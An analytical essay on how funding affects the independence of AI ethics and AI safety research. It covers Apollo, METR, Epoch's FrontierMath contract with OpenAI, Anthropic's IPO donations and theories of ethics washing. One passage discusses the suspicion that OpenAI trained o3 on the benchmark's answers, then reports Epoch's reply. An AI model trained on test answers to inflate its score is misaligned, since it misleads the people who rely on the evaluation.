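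The incentives became more complicated in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. It raised money from investors and began to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents that write code. It plans to give priority to customers leading the development or use of such agents, which may well include companies whose models it evaluates.

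Apollo put the product team in a separate arm and still pays for some of its research with philanthropic money. It also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold the seat. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. These are sensible protections, but the other two directors can outvote the mission director unless the seat carries a veto.

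### Caps, unrestricted gifts and pooled money

Some organisations limit corporate funding rather than refuse it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center currently has no corporate funding, and in the past its corporate gifts never exceeded 10 per cent of its annual budget. A centre that kept to such a limit could survive losing every corporate donor, so those donors would have little power over it as a whole.

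A cap gives much less protection to individual researchers. The Berkman Klein Center used its corporate gifts for a small number of projects, and a project could depend entirely on one company even if the centre did not. A cap on the whole budget also doesn't show whether corporate money is concentrated in the research that matters most to the donors.

Unrestricted gifts address a different problem, that of donors who want to direct the work. Google's offer to Stark had no conditions, so he could have criticised emotion-detecting AI as harshly as he liked. Google still chose his proposal from those it received and could decide later whether to support him again, so an unrestricted gift doesn't rule out industrial selection. But Google chose a researcher who might well have criticised the industry, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies fund only sympathetic researchers.

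Pooled funds put an intermediary between the donor and the researcher. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the organization receives money from several such funds and recommends that most donors give through every.org, which passes donations on in batches with no conditions attached. A donor whose money arrives in a batch has little chance to bargain over a report. But pooling can make it harder to see who gave the money. METR's ban on donations from AI company staff still applies, but enforcing it probably depends on donors being honest or on somebody checking before the money reaches the pool. Pooling also moves the choice of which researchers to fund from the donors to the fund's manager.

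### Disclosure rules

A disclosure rule allows researchers to take money as long as other people can find out about it, but how much they can find out varies. Data & Society refuses gifts from donors whose identity it doesn't know, but allows donors to remain anonymous to the public. Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy* requires the institute to disclose every corporate donation, including membership of its corporate programmes, but an individual donor may stay anonymous if the institute and the university both approve. A company's founder who gave his own money might therefore stay anonymous when the company could not.

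Disclosure thresholds also leave gaps. Epoch lists only donations of at least $70,000 and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. A single smaller sum is unlikely to matter to a large organisation, but ten contracts of $29,000 would add up to $290,000.

Confidentiality agreements are a bigger obstacle, because an organisation that promises to disclose its conflicts of interest can disclose only what those agreements allow. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted within the organisation, and applies them to information that includes funding and relationships with AI companies. METR needs some secrecy, because companies would not show it unreleased models otherwise.

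### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch ran into this problem with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models that it launched in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at around the same time as the announcement, but the arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, when a contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

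Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI as a safeguard.

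These replies answer the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, as far as a verbal agreement can. But the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI, and people who read o3's impressive score in December had no easy way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test. Those readers needed to know who could see the problems as well as who funded them, since a company that pays for a test without seeing the questions has far less opportunity to cheat.

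Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data. It lists OpenAI's part in developing FrontierMath, along with two OpenAI contracts from 2026, one for an audit of the benchmark's data. It has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting such work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the shares will gain value in the situations where its work matters most, so it will have more money to spend then. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in the companies driving that progress.

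### Authors who listed only their universities

Disclosure can also fail when authors leave out their own jobs. Casper and colleagues criticized the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* for not listing the company roles of five of its 17 authors. The companies were Meta, World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, and new AI rules could affect all of them. Casper and colleagues argue that a lawmaker who knew about these interests might have read the article's call for strong evidence before strict regulation very differently.

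Since October 2024, the article has carried a note that partly answers this concern. The note also states that the article gives only the authors' personal views. That may be true, but readers still can't tell which authors have an interest or what it is.

A better defence is that the article's authors also recommended a registry, testing of AI systems and incident reports, which someone who wanted only to delay regulation would have little reason to propose. Casper and colleagues call the industry ties "conveniently hidden", but the omission doesn't show that anyone meant to hide them. Some academics routinely sign articles with only their university's name, and several of these five were well known for their work in industry. Still, the authors could have named the companies in one line, and readers wouldn't have had to guess.

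### The academic-freedom objection

Since disclosure is unreliable, some people want universities to ban certain funders. Scholars who object usually say that a ban violates academic freedom. They argue that if a scientist finds someone willing to pay for her research, the university has no right to stop her.

Bans have failed over this objection before. Callender writes in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that Harvard's schools of public health and medicine banned tobacco money in 2002 and 2004, but that a council of the University of California's academic senate rejected a similar ban in 2007 by 43 votes to 4. The American Association of University Professors also opposed such bans. It holds, roughly, that researchers may accept any company's money if academics keep control of their methods, their conclusions and the decision to publish.

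The philosopher Callender finds this ironic, because the association developed its definition of academic freedom in 1915 partly in response to business influence. The University of Pennsylvania had just dismissed the economist Scott Nearing, who campaigned against child labour while several of its trustees represented industries that relied on it.

Callender thinks the association's condition is too weak, because industrial selection can mislead a field even when every researcher keeps full control of her own study and peer reviewers notice nothing wrong. He argues that scholars can't appeal to free inquiry to defend taking money from companies that set out to corrupt it. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom used to justify it.

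The comparison with slavery is strained, because someone who sells himself gives up all his later choices, while a professor with a three-year grant can refuse the next one. Callender is more convincing when he points out that universities already restrict research. Ethics boards can stop an experiment, some universities forbid classified work, and in 2019 Berkeley, MIT, Oxford and others suspended new funding from the Chinese company Huawei. Academic freedom has never been absolute, so each restriction should be judged by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

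Whether a university should ban AI companies' money depends on what the companies have done. Callender's argument concerns industries that systematically misrepresent science, and his main example is fossil fuels, where internal documents and years of investigation support the charge. He mentions data science in passing as another industry that uses tobacco's methods. But nobody has assembled comparable evidence about the large AI companies, and without it his argument doesn't justify a university-wide ban on their money. A ban would also do the most harm to researchers whose departments, unlike Stark's, couldn't replace the lost funding.

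The objection mostly doesn't apply to Stark's own refusal or AI Now's rule, because Stark restricted nobody but himself and someone who dislikes AI Now's rule can work elsewhere. Conferences can also refuse a company's sponsorship without rejecting papers by its employees. Data & Society promises in *Our Supporters* to protect the independence of its researchers' and fellows' individual funding relationships, which leaves them a good deal of freedom. A fellow could presumably hold a grant that the institute itself would turn down.

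## Is money from foundations and AI fortunes independent money?

Researchers who refuse company money usually have to ask foundations, rich individuals or governments for funding. Private donors pay for much of the work in AI ethics and AI safety, and several of them made their fortunes in technology. Whether this money is independent became a more pressing question on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Many of its owners have promised to give away much of their new wealth, and some of it will probably go to people who study AI's dangers.

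### Who pays for AI safety

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to give away the fortune he made co-founding Facebook. According to an Associated Press story published by KSL, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community. But a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026, implies a total of about $4 billion.

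AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) That is about 4 per cent of the larger total or 8 per cent of the smaller one. The figure may leave out grants for AI policy. Even a small part of Coefficient's budget can be most of a young organisation's income.

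The other well-known donor is Jaan Tallinn, whose money came from Skype. The New Republic places him and Moskovitz "firmly in the E.A. camp". Both are among the best-known private donors to AI safety, and both invested in Anthropic long before the public could. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The move removes their private interest, but the nonprofit will presumably have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

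OpenAI has offered grants for safety research since 2023, and some funding programmes mix company money with public and charitable money. AlgorithmWatch describes one in Britain, the Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, philanthropists, venture capitalists and industry. A researcher funded by such a programme might truthfully say that a government body supports her work while spending some of a company's money.

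### Who pays for AI ethics

Most of the foundations that fund AI ethics draw on older fortunes. In October 2025, ten of them launched Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That averages $100 million a year across democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, so research on AI's harms will get only part of it.

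Four of the ten members have roots in technology. Pierre Omidyar, who started the Omidyar Network, founded eBay. David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard, Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus, and Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. The Siegel Family Endowment is a borderline case because its money comes from a hedge fund that uses computers to trade. Ford's fortune came from cars, MacArthur's from insurance, Mellon's from banking, Lumina's from student loans and Doris Duke's largely from tobacco. The Open Society Foundations, which are not on the list of members, spend money George Soros made in finance.

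Whether a donor still gains when AI companies do well matters more than where the fortune came from. Nobody would expect the Doris Duke Foundation to protect cigarette makers today because its founder inherited a tobacco fortune. Mozilla is a more awkward case, because Google has long provided most of its browser business's income in return for being the default search engine. Index funds are likely to buy Anthropic's shares, so the other foundations may soon own a little of the company through any index funds in their endowments, but a stake that small is unlikely to influence a grant.

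These foundations also have opinions about AI. John Palfrey, the president of the MacArthur Foundation, said at the launch of Humanity AI that the stakes are "too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies". One planned recipient is the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a data privacy campaign group, according to EPIC's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025). A foundation that prefers critics of the industry can bias a field just as a company can, by funding people who already agree with it. But it has no product to protect, so it loses nothing if a researcher it funds finds that an AI system is harmless.

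A pooled fund also reduces the number of separate funding decisions. Three of DAIR's four founding funders (Ford, MacArthur and Kapor) now belong to Humanity AI, which has a common fund under one executive director. If the members make more of their grants together, researchers will have fewer funders to turn to after a rejection.

### When one funder dominates

Similar worries about AI safety are older, because so much of the field's money came from one source. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field's most influential approach confused the study of extinction with longtermist ethics and reflected the values of very few people.

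In a separate account of writing the paper, Cremer and Kemp said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of it. Senior academics had tried to stop them from publishing it because they feared that criticism of effective altruism's central figures would lead funders such as Open Philanthropy to stop giving grants to the field. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

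Their account is therefore evidence of fear, not retaliation. But fear alone may make criticism rare. A professor who believes a paper will anger the funder may talk a student out of writing it, and the funder will never know about it.

An organisation with one main donor has the most to lose. Open Philanthropy reportedly supplied more than 90 per cent of the 2023 funding for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Even if its funder were tolerant, an organisation in that position would probably not survive losing the money.

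Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, answered some of its critics soon after the 2024 American election. He wrote that it turned down most applications, often because another funder suited them better, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Most of its spending on AI governance and policy, he said, had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, and it spent almost no time advocating particular policies itself.

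He also wrote that leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. When some readers doubted how common such criticism was, he posted examples that a colleague had collected. The examples show that people funded by Open Philanthropy could criticise AI companies in public, but they don't show how often this happened.

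This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the funder demanded agreement, but a weaker one for a scholar in Cremer and Kemp's position. If applicants can learn nothing from a rejection about the reason for it, as Muehlhauser said, an applicant who has criticised the funder can't tell whether the criticism was why they were rejected.

One critic replied that Open Philanthropy's tolerance of criticism mattered less than its main donor's. Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, and the critic estimated that about 95 per cent of the money it influenced came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which was giving some $600 million a year on its advice. The critic believed that Open Philanthropy would happily work with people who attacked it, but that someone who attacked Moskovitz might well lose a grant. Muehlhauser said the 95 per cent figure was wrong, particularly for his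 own team, which advised more than 20 other donors. He confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work, but said that other donors were willing to pay for it.

Muehlhauser himself wanted several more funders as large as Good Ventures. He noted that some organisations might prefer donors without Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies, a concern close to the critics' own.

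The grantmaker changed its name to Coefficient Giving partly to separate itself from Good Ventures. It now runs funds open to other donors and invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer, which it funds, that it had raised over $300 million from other donors in the last few years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing. Any new donors to its AI safety fund may well come from Anthropic.

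### What Anthropic's owners have promised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion, which rose to $93.5 billion after the banks running it used an option to buy more shares. Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists, but they and their staff have promised sums far larger than anything the movement has given away so far.

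Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity. Each owned about 240 million shares before the sale, so at $83 a share the pledges come to about $112 billion. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

Other employees can pledge shares to causes they choose. About half do, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for every share a newer employee gives. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could contribute about $53 billion. If both figures are right, most of the money in this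 programme would come from the company.

Anthropic has also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund might give to charities, pay groups of people directly, or help with AI's effects on jobs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, Anthropic will own the fund outright, and its board may add another 2 per cent of the shares each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

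The table values each promise at the offer price of $83.

| Promise | Approximate value | Who controls it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Voluntary; a founder can withdraw |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Each employee | Depends on staff keeping their promises |
| Company's matching shares | $46 billion | Anthropic, until staff give | Shares set aside, but staff must give first |
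| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | Anthropic | Shares committed; Anthropic decides how to spend them |

The total is about $250 billion, unless the staff pledges also include some of the founders' shares. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion is lower because it leaves out the founders, although it assumes a higher share price, about $95.

All of these values move with the share price. The founders' pledges were worth about $150 billion when trading opened at $111.50. Five days later, the shares had fallen below the offer price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

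Little of the money is available yet, because many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares through the offering, about 1.4 per cent of what each owned. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people who think AI is both dangerous and promising to feel more urgency.

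### Giving the shares but keeping votes

People can give away shares and still control how they are voted. Dario Amodei has an irrevocable right to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, according to the prospectus cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money permanently, usually gets an immediate tax deduction, and can later recommend which charities should receive it. These shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price. Amodei can't keep any of that money, but he still votes the shares on behalf of the charity that owns them.

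The votes make little practical difference because the founders control the company anyway. They jointly direct a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement matters more as an example of a gift that leaves the donor with some of an owner's rights.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a class of shares that pays Anthropic employees nothing but lets them vote on certain special matters. Employees hold these shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, these employees can overrule the trust that is supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission. This may be a sensible way to favour staff who care about more than their own wealth, but it gives employees who pledge more to charity more say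 over the company.

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, so a safety group with a grant from the fund would be taking company money in the ordinary sense. The shares in the fund carry no votes, which stops Anthropic from using its own charity to outvote other shareholders but doesn't make the fund independent.

### Who may receive the money

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the staff money will go to AI safety and to organisations linked to effective altruism. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. According to Dagens PS, the Financial Times found that over 60 current and former staff had made the Giving What We Can pledge.

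Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, however, so if half of them have pledged shares, more than 2,600 people will choose where the money goes. Most of them haven't made that pledge, and they may have different priorities. Even committed effective altruists may prefer malaria nets or animal welfare to AI safety. Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. In July, Coefficient raised its GiveWell commitment to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

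Within AI safety, Transformer expects money to go to groups that check companies' safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic recommended that leading companies have independent bodies review those claims, and required that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of that policy, raised the problem that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. METR refuses donations from staff at leading AI companies, so it will not receive this money directly.

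According to Transformer, groups that want AI companies to stop developing AI models, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are unlikely to get much funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient turns down most applicants, so one rejection is weak evidence for her charge. It would be more telling if donors from Anthropic supported dozens of groups that test and improve AI models but none that want to halt their development. The field would then contain little organised opposition to the company, even if every funded group were honest.

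### Judging the company behind the donations

Critics of these arrangements argue that a safety group can't fairly judge a company whose shares pay its salaries. An invented example can separate two reasons why this might be true. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year and receives half of it as Anthropic shares from the company's staff. It publishes a harsh report on Anthropic, and the share price falls by 5 per cent.

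If the group still holds this year's $5 million of shares, it loses $250,000, a loss it can avoid by selling shares on the day they arrive. Next year's gifts will also be worth $250,000 less if the donors give the same number of shares at the lower price. But if the report offends the donors and they stop giving, the group loses $5 million a year. Its dependence on the donors' goodwill is a much bigger problem than its exposure to the share price, and a rule about selling shares quickly would not reduce that dependence.

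Having many donors makes a group more independent only if those donors would react differently to its work. A group with 50 equal donors in different lines of work can offend a few of them and still keep most of its funding. If all 50 work at Anthropic, a single report might offend most of them, and a fall in the company's share price would make them all poorer. Safety groups could move from one dominant funder to thousands of small ones and still depend on a single company.

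Staff who want Anthropic to change might welcome a harsh report. They have read the company's warnings that AI could be catastrophic, and some may donate to critics because they trust outsiders more than their managers. One forum commenter predicted instead that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Both views are guesses, since most of the shares haven't been transferred.

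The temptation to soften a report can also be less selfish. If a report took 1 per cent off Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledges would lose about $1.1 billion. GiveWell's estimates imply that its recommended charities save a life for roughly $7,600, and at that rate $1.1 billion would save nearly 150,000 people. (The real figure would be far lower, because the cheapest ways of saving lives would run out and the founders will support other causes too.) Someone who takes such calculations seriously could feel a duty to soften the report even if she would gain no money by doing so.

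The same arithmetic can also favour publishing. If keeping quiet raised the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would rise by 800,000. So effective altruist ethics doesn't clearly recommend protecting Anthropic. But the evaluator would be weighing a visible loss to charity against a risk that nobody can measure, and she might be tempted to estimate that risk too low.

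The claim that these groups "can't" judge Anthropic is too strong, because people funded by Open Philanthropy criticised AI companies while its main donors owned part of one. But outsiders have good reason to trust a favourable report less when its authors hope for more donations from Anthropic's staff. A critical report from the same authors deserves more trust, because publishing it could lose them those donations.

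### Does a gift end the connection?

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The magazine AI Frontiers published the piece on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

The magazine has a side in this dispute. Its publisher is the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has written an essay there arguing that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. The centre reportedly got more than 90 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2023, yet three years later it was publishing attacks on the movement that Open Philanthropy had done so much to fund. That suggests that money from a dominant funder doesn't guarantee lasting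 loyalty, though the centre may have become bolder because it had found other money.

Plenty of evidence supports the closeness Williams describes, though one formal link ended when Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism left Anthropic's trust. In a parting statement published by Anthropic, he praised its leaders' commitment to safety. The title of Williams's piece makes the stronger claim that these ties leave the movement unable to stop the industry. Some effective altruists are among Anthropic's fiercest opponents, so the ties don't silence everyone, but they may still determine which members have the money to be heard.

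The worry about handing the future to AI concerns what effective altruists believe, and would be just as serious if none of them had ever owned shares in an AI company. Refusing Anthropic's money wouldn't change those beliefs. Humanists who took the lead would also need funders, and would have to ask the same questions about those funders.

Defenders of the new donors can reply that donated money is no longer tied to the company it came from. A charity that has sold its shares gains nothing if Anthropic prospers. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics and has written about the coming donations, adds that employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would claw back their gifts even if the AI industry collapsed. Charities had to worry about clawbacks after FTX failed because its founder's grants had come from fraud.

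This is right about cash that a charity already has, but most of the promised money hasn't reached charities yet. A founder who hasn't yet given will have more to give if Anthropic's value rises. An employee whose shares are in a donor-advised fund can't take them back, but can still choose which charities benefit. Even a charity that has received a grant may want another one next year.

A large endowment would come closest to meeting the defenders' description. If donors from Anthropic gave an evaluator $200 million in cash, with no conditions and no prospect of more, the evaluator could spend 5 per cent of that sum, or $10 million, each year however harshly it judged the company. The donors would still have chosen the evaluator, and might well have picked one whose methods they already liked.

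## What does a declaration of independence tell an outsider?

A journalist who reads that a researcher takes no money from big tech usually can't check the claim, and often can't judge the research either. How much weight she should give the statement depends on who else could have made it and what the researcher gave up to make it. Such statements became more valuable around 2019, when critics argued that companies were funding AI ethics research to avoid regulation.

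### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call this practice "ethics washing", by analogy with "greenwashing" by polluters. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger said that corporations hoping to profit from AI had created an "industry" of ethics washing. He thought they funded academic debate to give an illusion of action and stall real regulation. Herzog and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a sponsor that deliberately uses a research project to draw attention away from its own problems. They distinguish this from steering, in which researchers adopt a sponsor's questions in place of their own.

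Rodrigo Ochigame made a much more detailed accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). He had worked on AI ethics for 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito, and stopped in August 2019 after Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame argued that companies could accept voluntary principles and mild laws that required technical fixes, such as tests for bias, but not laws that banned a profitable product. He argued that research on making algorithms "fair" helped companies because it made the mild laws look sufficient. In 2019, for example, four American cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for less restrictive legislation in Washington state.

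His best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded group that the Media Lab had joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of software that estimates how risky a defendant is. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed such software altogether, because it usually relies on records of arrests and convictions, which are a poor guide to what people have done. The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. Ito complained to a billionaire financier that the group's members "water down stuff we try to say".

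The complaint carries weight because it came from the head of a member organisation, but it doesn't establish why the companies behaved as they did. Ochigame acknowledges that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold this software. He thinks this made it easier for them to add the concession that many experts believe nobody should be detained on a score alone. But it also makes it less clear why they would have diluted the criticism. They may have feared a precedent for facial recognition, a much larger market in which they all operated. Or a committee of companies, universities and campaign groups may have produced a bland statement without anyone planning it.

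Ochigame also goes too far in calling AI ethics a field "conjured by a corporate lobby". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in software that American law enforcement used, and academics would have had reason to study that bias no matter who paid them.

Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The best available defence comes from an evaluation of the fund through which Ito had financed much of this research, though it was not written as a reply. According to *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), the fund raised $26 million. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board, gave $10 million, and Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group gave another $10 million through Luminate.

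A quarter of the fund's grantees linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. At companies, these were mostly the mild changes Ochigame would have expected, such as assessments of bias at Amazon. But grantees also claimed a part in a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts and in two court rulings against using AI to implicate or imprison people. Money from a Microsoft director therefore seems to have helped people restrict a technology that Microsoft worked on. This is a counterexample to the idea that such donors pay only for harmless research, but it is weakened by the evaluators' heavy reliance on what grantees said about their own achievements, and by the fact that the fund's donors and financial manager commissioned the study.

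For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed employees responsible for ethics at technology companies. They argued that these employees worked within the industry's own assumptions: that talented people deserve their rewards, that problems have technical solutions and that the market limits what a company can do. Colleagues may then adopt only those of a sincere employee's proposals that fit these assumptions. If so, ethics washing can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Ito and Suleyman gave Ochigame roughly this explanation of the Partnership's trajectory. Metcalf, Moss and boyd all worked at Data & Society, which is on Ochigame's list of institutes with industry ties because its first grant came from Microsoft.

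*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection about how ethics circulates between companies and universities, reprints Ochigame's essay. In this exchange, companies gain a better reputation, and academics gain money and influence. If companies can buy a reputation for ethics, a researcher who can show that hers is not for sale has something scarce, and other researchers have a reason to claim it too.

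### Merton on scrutiny and motives

Scientists were making claims of this kind long before AI. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) listed four norms of science: disinterestedness, judging claims by impersonal standards, sharing findings, and organised scepticism. He knew of no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually selfless. He thought they had the same mixture of motives as everyone else, but that experts check one another's work so closely that they seldom gain by cheating.

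Merton thought this control weakens when scientists deal mainly with the public. Laypeople can't easily tell a genuine scientific claim from a spurious one, so others can use the authority of science for their own purposes.

For a follower of Merton, a researcher's sincerity matters less than whether others can check her work. But peer scrutiny protects much better against false results than against a company that chooses which questions people study. Ochigame describes in The Intercept how Cynthia Dwork came to lead a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and Ochigame believes her intentions were honest. Her managers encouraged the research because they were developing a new advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Any competent reader can check her mathematics, but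 doing so doesn't reveal why her employer liked the question.

DAIR's promise to do research free from big tech's influence is useful mainly because readers can learn from it something about who chose the questions, which they couldn't learn from a finished paper. They need the promise less when they judge DAIR's published answers, because other experts can test those.

A declaration of independence matters more from an organisation that evaluates unreleased AI models than from a theorist who publishes proofs. Hardly anyone outside the organisation can repeat its tests, so the scrutiny Merton relied on is mostly missing.

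Merton's norm of impersonal standards also implies that it is wrong to reject a claim because of who made it. An expert who has the data and the time should therefore examine the work and ignore the funder, but a legislator with ten minutes can't examine the work, so she has good reason to ask who paid for it.

### Gieryn on the edges of science

Later sociologists noticed that scientists also use norms like Merton's to promote themselves. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, described how scientists attribute selected qualities to science in order to set it apart from a rival activity. Those who succeed gain authority, money and freedom from political interference.

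One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more support for science. The clergy were one obstacle. They took credit when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid after national prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, never run, in which the country would pray for the patients of a single hospital and investigators would compare death rates before and after. Engineers were another obstacle, because many people believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without science. Gieryn concludes that scientists can present science as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, whichever best supports their claim to authority or resources.

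The Partnership on AI similarly described itself as "not a lobbying organization". In April 2018 its executive director told a congressional committee that it was merely a resource for policymakers, which aligned it with researchers, whom legislators tend to trust more than lobbyists. In November its staff asked academic members to contribute to the statement on the California bill, because the staff saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame concedes that this may not have met the legal definition of lobbying, so the Partnership's description of itself could be accurate as well as convenient.

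Critics of the AI companies also draw lines around what counts as science. Crary argues that expecting AGI soon because complex systems can develop surprising new features is "more religious than scientific", a distinction between science and religion that Tyndall also drew. According to AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction experts warn*, Meredith Whittaker, the institute's chief adviser, mocked a public warning about extinction as tech leaders overpromising their product, which treats the warning as advertising rather than science.

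People who do boundary work usually benefit from it, but they may still have put the boundary in the right place. Gieryn's examples include the US National Science Foundation, whose standards let it fund some physicists but no psychics. This rule is good even though the physicists it funds benefit from it. One has to look at the arguments for a warning about AI to find out whether it is science or advertising.

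### Bourdieu on the rewards of refusing

In *The Market of Symbolic Goods*, the French sociologist Bourdieu (1971) asked why artists and intellectuals so often look down on commercial success. As they became less dependent on the church and aristocratic patrons, they began to judge one another by their own standards. A painter who pleased the buying public might lose the respect of other painters. The more independent such a group becomes, the more it disapproves of anyone who gives outside powers influence over it. It punishes them with what Bourdieu calls "symbolic exclusion".

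In these circles, people can gain standing by giving up money. Bourdieu calls such standing symbolic capital, and in a chapter of *Practical Reason* he retells a story about a duke who gave his son a purse of money. Six months later the son boasted that he hadn't spent any of it, and the duke threw the purse out of the window. The son learned that a nobleman shows his rank by not caring about money. Symbolic capital is valuable only among people who recognise it, so a quarrel at court over who should bow first seems absurd to outsiders.

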